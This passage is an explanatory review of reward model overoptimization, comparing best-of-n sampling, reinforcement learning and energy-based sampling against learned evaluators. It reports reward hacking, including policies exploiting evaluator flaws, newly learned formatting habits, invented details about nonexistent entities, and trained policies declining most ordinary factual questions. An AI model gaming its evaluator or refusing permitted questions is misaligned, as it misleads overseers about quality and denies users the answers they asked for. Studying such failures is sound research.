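# Learned evaluators trained against weak optimizers and then used against strong ones

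## What learned evaluators are and what makes an optimizer strong

A learned evaluator is a machine-learning model that scores an output, such as an image or an answer to a question. Developers use one when they want good outputs but have no rule that defines "good". For example, people can read two replies and pick the more helpful one, and a model can learn to predict their picks. The developers then use the model's scores to get better outputs. Here, "optimizer" means any procedure that shifts outputs towards high evaluator scores. (Engineers also use the word for something different, the gradient method that fits a network's weights.) The model that produces the outputs is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning.

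An evaluator usually learns from an ordinary policy's outputs before optimization begins, and the optimizer then produces outputs less and less like them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of length. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, the evaluator learns to reward length, and an optimizer will keep lengthening answers after the extra words stop helping. More generally, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), strong optimization moves the policy into regions that the evaluator's training data barely covered, where superficial correlates of quality dominate the score.

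### Three kinds of evaluator

The most common kind for language models is the reward model. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard recipe. Developers take a language model and add a small layer that turns its final internal state into a single number. Each training example consists of a prompt and two responses, A and B, one of which a labeller preferred. The Bradley-Terry formula turns the two scores into a probability:

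P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r is the score. A lead of one point for A means a 73% chance that the labeller prefers A, and a lead of three points means 95%. Training minimizes the average of −log P over the pairs, which makes the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible under the model. Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding a constant to every score changes nothing, and a score of 7 has no meaning by itself. The loss contains no term for responses that nobody compared, so the model's scores for those come from generalization.

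A judge is a language model that grades outputs in words. The easiest way to make one is to give an existing model some instructions, the user's question and two responses, and ask which response is better. The instructions typically warn the model not to favour the first response or the longer one. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) lists position, verbosity and self-preference among the known biases of judges. Developers can also fine-tune a judge on labelled comparisons, much as they would train a reward model. Some judges write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Lambert notes that judges still tend to score below dedicated reward models on reward-model benchmarks.

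Energy functions come from a different tradition, the modelling of images and other data, and their sign runs the other way: low energy marks likely data. Song and Kingma (2021), in *How to Train Your Energy-Based Models*, write the probability of an output x as

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z

where E is the energy and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Nobody can compute Z for realistic data, because it runs over every possible output. Training gets round this by contrast. Each update lowers the energy of real data and raises the energy of samples drawn from the model's own current distribution. When the samples match the data, the two pushes cancel and learning stops. There is a circularity in this, which *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) identifies as a main reason why such models are hard to train: a better energy function requires good samples, and good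 samples require an energy function that already has roughly the right shape.

A reward model is usually trained on pairs from a policy that has not yet been optimized against it, whereas every update to an energy function uses samples from a sampler running on that function. The sampler acts as an optimizer during training, but normally a weak one. In *On the Anatomy of MCMC-Based Maximum Likelihood Learning of Energy-Based Models* (2019), as in most such work, it stops after a fixed number of steps, whether or not it has converged.

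### Optimizers and the distance they move a policy

Best-of-n is the simplest optimizer. The policy produces n outputs for a prompt, the evaluator scores them all, and the user receives the one with the highest score. The policy's weights do not change.

Reinforcement learning does change them. The policy produces outputs, the evaluator scores them, and an update makes high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely; then the cycle repeats, often thousands of times. Left to run without any restraint, the ideal end point is a policy that produces nothing but the single highest-scoring output, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, and the policy maximizes

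average score − b × KL(new policy, starting policy)

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For two policies, it is the logarithm of the ratio of an output's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one, averaged over the new policy's outputs. Identical policies have a divergence of zero. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If every output the new policy produces is ten times as probable as it was under the old policy, the divergence is 2.3 nats.

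The exact solution to the penalized problem multiplies each output's probability under the starting policy by exp(score/b), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. A larger b reduces the influence of the scores and keeps the policy closer to the starting one. Korbak and colleagues use this solution to recast this kind of training as Bayesian updating.

The optimizer for an energy function is a sampler, usually a Langevin sampler. It starts with random noise, then repeatedly shifts the sample a little in the direction that lowers the energy fastest and adds a little fresh noise. Song and Kingma state that the samples are guaranteed to follow exp(−E)/Z exactly in the limit as the step size approaches zero and the number of steps grows without bound. This is formally very close to penalized reinforcement learning, because both procedures ideally produce a distribution that weights outputs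 by the exponential of a score. In practice, it matters how close a real run of either procedure gets to that ideal.

Best-of-n has a KL divergence too, and the literature nearly always computes it from a formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 10 the formula gives 1.4 nats, for n = 1,000 it gives 5.9, and for n = 60,000 it gives 10.0. Sampling sixty times as much, from 1,000 draws to 60,000, adds only about four nats. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is an upper bound, not an equality. Their counterexample is a policy with two equally likely outputs. However large n is, the resulting policy cannot move more than log 2, about 0.7 nats, from the original, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is nearly exact when each output is so improbable that n draws almost never repeat one. Long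 texts usually meet that condition, but short answers may not.

KL is a convenient measure of optimization strength within a single method, but a poor way to compare methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, and they advise against comparing the two by KL. A policy can drift in ways unrelated to the score, which increases KL without improving the score, while a small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour a great deal and add little KL.

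### The gold evaluator

Checking whether a high score means a good output requires a separate measure of quality. Human labels would be very expensive, because the effects are small and every curve needs many measurements. Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold evaluator, whose scores counted as correct by definition. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels and kept the rest for validation. They then optimized a policy against each small model and scored the results with the gold one. The small model's score is called the proxy score, and the large model's is the gold score. Because each extra measurement took only computing time, they could extend best-of-n to 60,000 draws.

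In this design, overoptimization is the stage at which the proxy score still rises while the gold score falls. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, where a model does worse on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy improves its proxy score on new prompts as well as old ones, but a higher proxy score no longer means it is closer to the goal.

Other groups have kept the design and changed the models. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b provides the training labels for much smaller judges and then grades the policies trained against those judges. Every version has the same weakness, which is that the gold evaluator is itself a learned model and an optimizer may arrive at outputs that it overrates. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that their set-up captures the mismatch between proxy and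 labels but not any mismatch between the labels and what people want. They also raised the possibility that reward models make correlated errors. The problem is sharper in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) because its 32-billion-parameter gold model and its proxies belong to one model family. The paper acknowledges that part of its measured advantage could reflect agreement with the gold model rather than human preference.

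Such errors also occur outside the laboratory design. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* reports that some judges reward responses that consist only of punctuation, and that errors of this sort can carry over between judges from different families. If the gold evaluator and the proxy overrate the same outputs, the gold score stays up when true quality falls, and the experiment underestimates overoptimization. A fall in the gold score is therefore stronger evidence of overoptimization than a steady score is of its absence.

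### Three meanings of "stronger"

The strength of an optimizer can mean quite different things. In best-of-n sampling, it means the number of samples. The policy doesn't change, so a larger n only reaches further into the tail of the policy's existing output distribution.

In reinforcement learning, a stronger optimizer generally means one with more training steps or a weaker penalty. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) gives a clear example, in which a policy was trained on medical questions against a rubric, a checklist of points that earn credit. For about the first 240 steps, the proxy and gold scores rose together. The gold score then peaked at 31.2% and declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. By step 600 the policy was worse than at step 240, but anyone watching only the proxy score would have seen steady progress. More steps of Langevin sampling make an optimizer stronger in much the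 same sense.

The third meaning is a more capable policy. Wang and colleagues expect reward hacking (their wider term for policies that raise the score without doing the task) to get worse as models become more capable, because a capable policy has more ways to satisfy a flawed evaluator. Gao and colleagues did not see this when they tested policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same size. This result deserves limited weight because it rests on two sizes of GPT-3-era model, and Gao and colleagues warn that their trends may break once policies can manipulate an evaluator on purpose. Such a change would not show up in n, the number of steps or KL.

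### A worked example: one flaw in 100,000

An evaluator that looks excellent under a weak optimizer may fail under a strong one. Suppose that one ordinary output in 100,000 contains some flaw, such as a stray string of symbols, and that the evaluator wrongly adds 10 points for it. The scores of ordinary outputs otherwise differ by a point or two.

A training set of 100,000 pairs contains 200,000 outputs, about two of which have the flaw. If the evaluator misranks the two pairs containing them by 10 points each, they add roughly 0.0002 to the average Bradley-Terry loss, compared with a loss of 0.69 for random guessing. The training signal against the flaw is therefore very weak. A validation set of 10,000 pairs will most likely contain no output with the flaw and leave the evaluator's measured accuracy unaffected.

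A best-of-n optimizer selects the flawed output whenever it is among the n draws, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ. The table compares this with what happens when the evaluator has only ordinary noise, meaning a random error on every output that is independent of quality and, in this case, has the same spread as quality.

| Draws (n) | KL by the formula (nats) | Chance that the flawed output wins | Real gain if the only error is ordinary noise (standard deviations of quality) |
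|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 | 0.016% | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 1% | 2.3 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 45% | 3.0 |

A team that tests with best-of-16 would need thousands of prompts to see the flaw once, but with 60,000 draws per prompt, the flaw determines which answer is selected for nearly half of the prompts.

In reinforcement learning, the ideal policy weights outputs exponentially by score, so it responds to the size of the evaluator's error, whereas best-of-n uses only the ranking of the scores and can never make an output more than n times as likely as it was. Suppose the penalty is b = 1 and every output except the flawed one scores 0. The ideal policy multiplies the flawed output's probability by exp(10), about 22,000, which turns 1/100,000 into 0.22 against a total of 1 for everything else. After rescaling, the flaw appears in 0.22/1.22 of all outputs, or about 18%. The average score rises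 by 1.8 points with no real improvement, yet the policy is only about 1.6 nats from its start, less than the formula allows for best-of-16. The flaw's share also changes steeply with the penalty, from 0.15% at b = 2 to above 99.9% at b = 0.5. These figures describe the ideal policy. A real run has to sample the flaw before it can reinforce it, but a run that scores 500,000 outputs should sample it about five times early on, and more often with each update after that.

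Gao and colleagues derive that when quality and noise are both normally distributed, the real gain equals the gain in score multiplied by the share of the score's variance that comes from quality. If quality and noise have equal variance, half of the apparent improvement is real. The score overstates the improvement, but more optimization still helps, as the last column of the table shows. Because noise of this kind can shrink the gain but not reverse it, the falling gold scores in experiments must have another cause.

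Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version of this contrast in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If the evaluator's errors have heavy tails, meaning that huge errors are not extremely rare, then some policies reach arbitrarily high scores with almost no KL divergence from the starting policy and are no better than it. If the errors have light tails and are independent of quality, relaxing the KL penalty makes true quality rise without limit. When they examined real reward models, the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched directly for strings that score highly under one model, Starling 7B-alpha. The strings they found were so improbable that a policy producing the best one just 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 points.

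That is a fair objection to the worked example, which assumes a rare flaw that the policy can still reach, but the worry remains. Their main sample of 16,000 ordinary responses had only about a 15% chance of including a flaw that occurs once in 100,000 responses. Their reassuring theorem also requires errors to be independent of quality, and they think that errors in practice probably are not.

Some evaluator errors do harm even under weak optimization. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) analyzes a toy model with a handful of possible outputs and an initial true reward of 0.31. When the evaluator overrates outputs that are initially rare, optimization first raises the true reward to about 0.67, then lowers it to 0.40 as pressure increases. If the evaluator instead overrates an output that is already common, a selection budget of two cuts the true reward to 0.04. Weak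 optimizers expose errors on common outputs, which developers can then find and fix, so the errors that remain are disproportionately ones that only a stronger optimizer will reach.

Developers have several options when an evaluator will face a stronger optimizer than the one behind its training data. They can avoid the mismatch by using the evaluator only with the optimizer that took part in its training, at the same strength. They can also limit the optimizer with a KL penalty, a cap on n or early stopping. Some researchers would combine several evaluators, hoping that the others won't share one evaluator's errors. Others would change the training data, either by collecting new labels on the policy's outputs as it changes or by adding outputs designed to attack the evaluator. Finally, developers can make the evaluator itself more capable by using a larger model that reasons before scoring.

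## Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning against the same reward model

How much these options can achieve depends on how output quality changes as an optimizer gets stronger. Gao and colleagues first measured this by running best-of-n and reinforcement learning against the same reward models and scoring both with the same gold evaluator, so the two optimizers can be compared directly.

### The set-up and the two fitted curves

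The policy was a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, fine-tuned on human demonstrations of instruction following. In each of the 100,000 training pairs, the response with the higher gold score was labelled as preferred, so the labels had none of the random disagreement that human labellers show. The researchers did reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that restrains how far each update moves the policy, and set the KL penalty to zero in nearly all runs. Afterwards they shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero and rescaled the gold scores to a variance of one.

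They then plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Each method gave a simple curve:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

R is the gain in gold score, a sets how fast quality improves at first, and b sets how fast the improvement wears off. Each method has its own coefficients. Gao and colleagues link a to ordinary noise in the proxy, which wastes a constant share of the optimization. They link b to failures on outputs unlike the training data, which they think are the main reason the gold score eventually falls.

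The researchers chose these formulas by trying several and keeping the ones that fitted and extrapolated best, rather than deriving them from theory. The reinforcement learning curve cannot be right near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) fixes this, but the resulting curve extrapolated much worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) later found that the original curve also describes methods that train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, with quality measured by win rates judged by GPT-4. The logarithmic curve had half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n curve, did about as well as the logarithmic one, so the rise and fall in quality is much better established than the logarithmic form.

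### Where each curve peaks

The best-of-n curve has slope a − 2bd, so it peaks at d = a/(2b), where the gold score is a²/(4b). At twice that distance, d = a/b, the gold score is back to its starting value of zero.

For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b·log d − b, which is zero at the peak, d = exp(a/b − 1). There, a − b·log d equals b, so the peak score is b·exp(a/b − 1). The gain falls to zero at d = exp(a/b), about 2.7 times the peak distance.

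The table gives a worked example of each. The coefficients are invented, but chosen so that reinforcement learning needs more KL and peaks higher, as it did in the experiments.

| | Best-of-n (a = 1, b = 0.2) | Reinforcement learning (a = 0.6, b = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| d at the peak | 2.5 | 7.4 |
| KL at the peak (nats) | 6.25 | 55 |
| Gold score at the peak | 1.25 | 1.48 |
| Gold score at 6.25 nats | 1.25 | 1.04 |
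| KL at which the gain is gone (nats) | 25 | 403 |

In this example, the gold score under best-of-n peaks at about 1,400 draws per prompt. Sixteen draws give a score of 0.99, nearly 80% of the maximum. Using 60,000 draws, about forty times the best n, gives 1.16 and loses only 7% of the gain. Losing all of the gain would take about 200 billion draws per prompt, because KL grows only with the logarithm of n.

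Reinforcement learning has no such limit. Gao and colleagues found that, without a penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d, the square root of KL, grows roughly in proportion to the steps. A run with twice as many steps as it needs to reach the peak ends at about twice the peak's d, where the formula gives 61% of the peak gain for any coefficients. The curve falls more gently than the best-of-n curve, but an ordinary training run can go far past the peak.

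### A forecast from 1,000 draws to 60,000

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then extended the experiment to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the curve fitted to the weaker searches predicted the results of the stronger ones well. They also extrapolated the reinforcement learning curve from small distances to larger ones, but only the best-of-n result was predicted in advance.

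Developers can usually test an evaluator only under weak search, and such tests are of little use unless they help predict quality under strong search. Here they did, within one method. The result is also evidence against a rare and very damaging flaw in these reward models. A flawed output like the one in the earlier worked example would be selected far more often at 60,000 draws than at 1,000, and its low gold score would have pulled the average well below the predicted curve.

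The forecast extended from 1,000 draws to 60,000, but this increased d, the distance against which the curve is plotted, by only about 30%, from 2.4 to 3.2. The forecast also required gold scores from weaker optimization, so a developer with only proxy scores could not have made it. Gao and colleagues never found a satisfactory formula for the proxy scores themselves, because their fits were too low at larger distances.

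The smooth curve is an average over many prompts, and results on single prompts are erratic. In one example, a 12-million-parameter proxy chose among answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Best-of-10 returned "A sponge". From 100 to 1,000 draws, the winner was a sentence about tornadoes, which the gold evaluator scored far lower than the sponge. At 30,000 draws, the winner was a pothole, which the answer called a structural weakness that lets water in. The gold evaluator gave the pothole 0.55 and the sponge 0.48, so the evaluator used as the standard was also wrong on this prompt.

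### Why KL misleads when the methods differ

Reinforcement learning uses more KL than best-of-n both to improve the policy and to damage it. Gao and colleagues attribute this to the way reinforcement learning searches, with each update starting from the last policy so that changes accumulate. The pattern has held up since, and *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) cites later work in which best-of-n often achieved a better win rate for its KL than reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

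When plotted against KL, the gold score rises and falls more slowly under reinforcement learning than under best-of-n sampling. This makes reinforcement learning look like the gentler optimizer, but only because of the choice of axis. In the example above, reinforcement learning peaks at 55 nats, where the best-of-n formula gives a gold score of about −3.5. No one could observe that score in practice, because reaching 55 nats with best-of-n would take more than 10²⁴ draws.

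The proxy score is a fairer axis because both methods optimize it. The two curves look much more alike when plotted against it. Reinforcement learning starts with a larger gap between proxy and gold scores, so it needs a higher proxy score to match the gold score of best-of-n. It then reaches a higher peak gold score.

This result complicates the claim that a stronger optimizer always does worse. Reinforcement learning can make the policy often write outputs that it would almost never have written at the start. That makes it the stronger optimizer in an ordinary sense, yet its best result was better. The experiment supports the narrower claim that each method loses quality when pushed past its own peak. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* gives a general reason not to expect methods to rank by how far they move the policy. A method that moves it further may do so in directions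 where the evaluator stays accurate, while a small shift can concentrate the policy on a flaw close to where it started. The higher peak is useful only to a developer who stops near it, and the proxy score doesn't show where it is, because the score keeps rising both before and after the peak.

### The comparison with 2026 models

*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) ran both optimizers on the same proxies, built from newer open models of 1 to 2 billion parameters. The gold score was the average of two 8-billion-parameter reward models from different families. Two judges from a third family agreed with it on about 86% of sampled pairs. Best-of-n used up to 256 draws, at most 4.5 nats, and reinforcement learning ran for 600 steps with a small KL penalty.

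Under reinforcement learning, the gold score flattened out instead of collapsing. In one run it peaked at step 370, then stayed level while the proxy score kept climbing. By the end of training, 41% to 66% of the gain in proxy score had no matching gain in gold score, depending on the combination of policy and proxy. Wang, Du and colleagues attribute the plateau to the penalty. In an exploratory run with a looser penalty, the gold score fell slightly after its peak, by 0.067 standard deviations, compared with at most 0.007 under the two tightest settings. This fits the earlier experiment, where the main runs had no penalty and the gold score fell.

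To find out what each optimizer exploited, the researchers automatically rewrote responses to remove one feature at a time, such as headings and lists, and rescored them. With a Qwen policy and a Qwen proxy, formatting accounted for 35% of the unsupported gain at the end of reinforcement learning, but for none of it at step 100 and none at any point under best-of-n. Reinforcement learning had given the policy a new habit, which best-of-n could not do because it only selects among the habits the policy already has.

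The habits also depended on the proxy. The researchers asked the policies about 300 studies, laws, towns and other things that do not exist. The two starting policies invented details in 83% and 95% of cases, and training against the Qwen proxy raised this to between 97% and 100%. Training against the Llama proxy cut it to 17% and 30%, but those policies also left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, up from 10% and 21% before training. They usually explained how the user might look up the answer instead. Both proxies had almost the same accuracy on held-out comparisons, about 80%, so accuracy could not be used to predict which failure would follow.

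### Reward model size, data and policy size

With the policy and the data held fixed, larger reward models did better, and the coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same value of a for all sizes and let only b vary. At one nat, log d is zero, so the formula gives a gold score of a whatever b is, and a small reward model would look as good as a large one. At larger distances, their scores separate quickly. In the illustrative curve above, cutting b from 0.2 to 0.15 doubles the peak gold score, from 1.48 to 3.01.

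More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size predicted preferences barely better than chance, and optimizing against them achieved little. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons did not improve the gold score, while a single pass over 8,000 improved it substantially. Larger reward models needed nearly as much data to pass this threshold, although Gao and colleagues note that other internal OpenAI results contradicted this, so it may be specific to their set-up.

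The coefficients varied less regularly with data size than with model size. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) addresses this with a law relating preference data to a KL budget. In the newer experiment, the unsupported share of the proxy gain under best-of-64 sampling averaged 42% for proxies trained on 5,000 pairs, 25% for 20,000 and 17% for 80,000.

Gao and colleagues also tested whether a reward model's robustness depends only on its loss on held-out comparisons. If so, a small model trained on a lot of data would be as robust as a large model trained on little data with the same loss. They found only weak evidence for this.

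Their finding that a 6-billion-parameter policy overoptimized no more than a 1.2-billion-parameter one has some indirect support. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, used 19 reward models as pass-or-fail checks on two Llama policies' answers to mathematics problems. With a fixed score threshold, 16 of the 19 passed wrong answers from the 70-billion-parameter policy more often than wrong answers from the 8-billion-parameter one. When Iyengar reset the threshold for each policy so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 did so, which is what chance would give. The larger policy's right and wrong answers had both scored higher. Best-of-n ranks one policy's outputs against each other, so a uniform rise in scores does not change which output it selects.

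Rafailov and colleagues found what looks like the opposite when they trained policies of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. The smallest policy reached much higher KL under the same penalty and overoptimized almost at once, while the largest overoptimized less. However, their methods use the policy's own change in log-probability as the score instead of a separate reward model, so a larger policy is also a larger evaluator. The result may therefore reflect evaluator size more than policy size, in which case the two studies agree.

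### Verifiers and rising sample counts

All the gold scores so far come from learned models, which have the weakness that the pothole exposed. Mathematics problems provide a standard that avoids it, because the final answer is either right or wrong.

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, trained an evaluator to estimate the probability that a solution is correct. For each training problem, they sampled 100 solutions from a policy and labelled each one correct or incorrect based on its final answer. At test time, the policy generated many solutions to a new problem, and the verifier selected the one it scored highest. With a 6-billion-parameter verifier, accuracy improved up to 400 solutions per problem and then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a wider search eventually finds incorrect solutions that the verifier scores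 highly. Reward model experiments a year later showed the same rise and fall, measured by a gold score instead of real correctness.

They also found a partial remedy: letting the top-ranked solutions vote on the final answer, so that a solution with an abnormally high score has only one vote among several. With 100 solutions, voting worked best among the top three to five. With 3,200, it worked best among about the top 30.

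Later experiments did not always find a decline. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) drew up to 10,000 solutions per problem from two Llama 3 models and used an 8-billion-parameter reward model to choose among them. Accuracy rose at first and levelled off at around 100 samples. Coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct solution among the samples, kept rising past 95%, so the reward model was failing to pick out correct solutions that had been sampled. The levelling-off alone does not show that the search was exploiting the evaluator, because majority voting, which uses no learned evaluator, also levelled off.

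*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), by contrast, found that the advantage of a better verifier grew with the number of samples. It compared a verifier trained on labels for each step of a solution with one trained only on final answers, and the step-level verifier did better at every sample count tested.

One formula can produce all of these shapes. Iyengar derives it for a single problem whose solutions are drawn independently. Sort the possible scores into bins from lowest to highest. Let F(k) be the share of solutions that score in bin k or below, and c(k) the fraction of solutions in bin k that are correct. The accuracy of best-of-n is then the sum over all bins of

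(F(k)ⁿ − F(k−1)ⁿ) × c(k)

The first factor is the probability that the highest of n scores lands in bin k. As n grows, all the probability moves to the top bin, and accuracy approaches the fraction of correct solutions in that bin, regardless of how well the verifier does on average.

Suppose that 90% of solutions get ordinary scores, and 20% of those are correct. Another 9.9% get high scores, and 80% of those are correct. The remaining 0.1% get extreme scores. The table compares two verifiers that differ only in how many of the solutions with extreme scores are correct.

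| Solutions drawn | Accuracy if 30% of extreme scorers are correct | Accuracy if 90% are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 26% |
| 10 | 59% | 59% |
| 100 | 75% | 81% |
| 1,000 | 48% | 86% |
| 10,000 | 30% | 90% |

If 80% of the extreme scorers were correct, as in the bin below, accuracy would level off at 80%. Real verifiers can differ this much from one task to the next. Iyengar tested a scorer that combines many verifiers by using it to choose among 4 to 64 solutions. Its top pick was right 86% to 93% of the time on a set of competition mathematics problems, but only about 43% of the time on graduate-level science questions, where filtering the answers with a single call to an ordinary judge did better.

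Some recent verifiers have shown encouraging results with small numbers of samples. *Critique to Verify* (2025) trained a verifier on sets of 8 candidate solutions and found that it still improved selection with 16. *FineVerify* (2026) splits a research question into smaller ones and checks each candidate answer against them. Its accuracy on a web-research benchmark rose from 49.5% with one sample to 70.0% with 16. These are real gains, but the two verifiers in the table are also nearly indistinguishable with so few samples.

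A verifier can do damage sooner when it guides the search than when it only chooses among finished solutions. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compares beam search with sampling the same number of complete solutions without a verifier. In beam search, a policy proposes several candidates for the next step of a solution, a verifier scores the partial solutions, and only the best few continue. With a single solution, the verifier helped, by more than 20 percentage points in some settings. But on the harder of two benchmarks, beam search guided by a verifier trained on final answers fell behind plain sampling at 4 solutions and was about 20 points behind at 32.

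The comparison measured coverage, so plain sampling succeeded if any of its 32 solutions was correct, even though a user would still have to find that solution. The experiment therefore does not show that guided search gives worse final answers, but it does show that the verifier discards correct work. Yu and colleagues traced the failed searches and found that in 77% to 89% of them, the policy had produced a promising partial solution at every step, but the verifier had discarded all the promising ones at some point. Guided search's deficit at 32 solutions grew with difficulty, from 3 points on the easiest problems to 24 on the hardest. It reached 33 points when the verifier's training had included no problems of the hardest level. On those unfamiliar problems, choosing partial solutions at random, with only a mild preference for high scores, kept a promising one about 11 points more often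 than choosing the highest-ranked ones.

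## The case for using an evaluator only with the optimizer it was trained with

An energy function is trained on samples from the optimizer that will later use it, unlike the reward models and verifiers in those experiments. Research on energy-based models therefore shows how an evaluator behaves with the optimizer it was trained with, and what changes when that optimizer runs for longer. Some of the results support using the evaluator only with that optimizer, at the strength used in training, and accepting that it scores many inputs wrongly.

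### How an energy function learns from its own sampler

Training adjusts the weights of the energy network so that real data become as probable as possible under p(x) = exp(−E(x))/Z. This means minimizing the average of −log p(x) over the data, which equals

(average of E(x) over the data) + log Z

Although nobody can compute Z, its logarithm has a convenient derivative. When a weight w changes slightly, log Z changes by minus the average change in energy, where the average runs over outputs drawn from the model's own distribution. The gradient is therefore

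(average of ∂E/∂w over the data) − (average of ∂E/∂w over samples from the model)

This gives training its two opposing pushes, down on the energy of the data and up on that of the samples. A Langevin sampler supplies the samples by repeating the step

new x = x − (ε²/2) × ∂E/∂x + ε × z

Here z is fresh random noise for every pixel and ε is the step size. Because ε sets the size of both the downhill move and the noise, the sequence of images (the chain) eventually settles into the model's distribution instead of sliding to the nearest minimum.

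How soon it settles depends on where it starts. Contrastive divergence, which Geoffrey Hinton introduced in 2002, starts each chain at a real training example and runs only a few steps. *Optimizing the Unknown* (2025) gives the quantity that this method tries to minimize:

KL(data, model) − KL(short-run samples, model)

The difference is zero when a few steps of sampling leave the data distribution unchanged. Persistent chains instead store their final states in a replay buffer and continue from there at the next update. Because the energy changes little between updates, a chain can approach the steady state over many updates of only a few steps each. Chains can also start from fresh noise every time. *Minimal-Dissipation Learning for Energy-Based Models* (2025) points out that with any of these starts, the samples never match the model's distribution exactly after a finite time. The training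 formula treats them as if they did.

### Realistic after 100 steps, oversaturated later

*On the Anatomy of MCMC-Based Maximum Likelihood Learning of Energy-Based Models* examined what this approximation does to the energy function. The researchers trained convolutional networks on photographs of flowers, faces and other subjects, running 100 Langevin steps from noise at each update. After training, 100 steps from noise produced realistic and varied images.

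They then let the sampler run much longer on the same energy function. The images became oversaturated and stopped looking like photographs, while their energy fell far below that of real photographs. Even chains that started at a real photograph drifted away from it. The researchers found the same defect in every earlier such model they examined, including some that their developers had described as approximate probability densities for the data.

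This is overoptimization in a very pure form. The evaluator and the type of optimizer stayed the same, and only the number of steps grew, yet the score kept improving while the images got worse. (People judged the images by eye, so no gold evaluator could share the error.)

Nothing in the training run indicated a problem. The usual quantity to watch, the difference between the average energy of the data and that of the samples, came close to zero after a few updates and then fluctuated around it, which is a sign of stable training. But the samples were always taken after 100 steps, so the difference contained no information about images that only a longer sampling run would reach.

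### Why adding steps does not make the energy correct

The obvious remedy is to train with more steps. At low noise this fails, because the network adapts to the number of steps. Suppose that the samples stop short of the data and so have higher energy. The next update raises their energy further and lowers that of the data, which makes the slope between them steeper, and the next samples travel further. If the samples instead overshoot to energies below the data's, the update flattens the slope. The balance comes when

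(average step length) × (number of steps) ≈ (distance from a noise image to a real one)

Doubling the number of steps therefore halves the step length. The chains still travel in nearly straight lines from noise, reach the data as the sampler stops, and never explore the region beyond it.

Nijkamp, Zhu and colleagues (2019) provide figures for checking this in a companion paper, *Learning Non-Convergent Non-Persistent Short-Run MCMC Toward Energy-Based Model*. They trained models of small images with 5 to 100 MCMC steps and recorded the average steepness of the energy along the chains. They measured image quality by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images. A lower FID indicates better images.

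| Steps in training | Average steepness | Steps × steepness | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.78 | 38.9 | 213 |
| 10 | 3.85 | 38.5 | 183 |
| 25 | 1.76 | 44.0 | 92 |
| 50 | 0.97 | 48.5 | 68 |
| 75 | 0.65 | 48.8 | 65 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 49.0 | 64 |

When the number of steps grows twentyfold, the product grows by only about a quarter. Image quality improves with more steps, but part of the improvement may come from the data, because the researchers added more noise to it for short runs. So a longer run gives better samples at its own length but does not bring the sampler to its steady state.

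Chains that start from data or a replay buffer fail differently at low noise. With almost no noise, sampling is plain descent, so a chain that starts at a real image soon finds something with lower energy. Every update then flattens the energy function, which can end up giving all images the same energy. Earlier researchers had prevented this with additions such as restarting some chains from noise, but they hadn't realized why these helped.

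### A worked example with one adjustable number

A model small enough to solve exactly shows how a bad energy function can produce good samples. Suppose each output is a single number and the data are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The energy is E(x) = a·x²/2, so the only parameter to train is a, and its correct value is 1. The sampler starts from noise with a standard deviation of 10 and uses ε² = 0.02.

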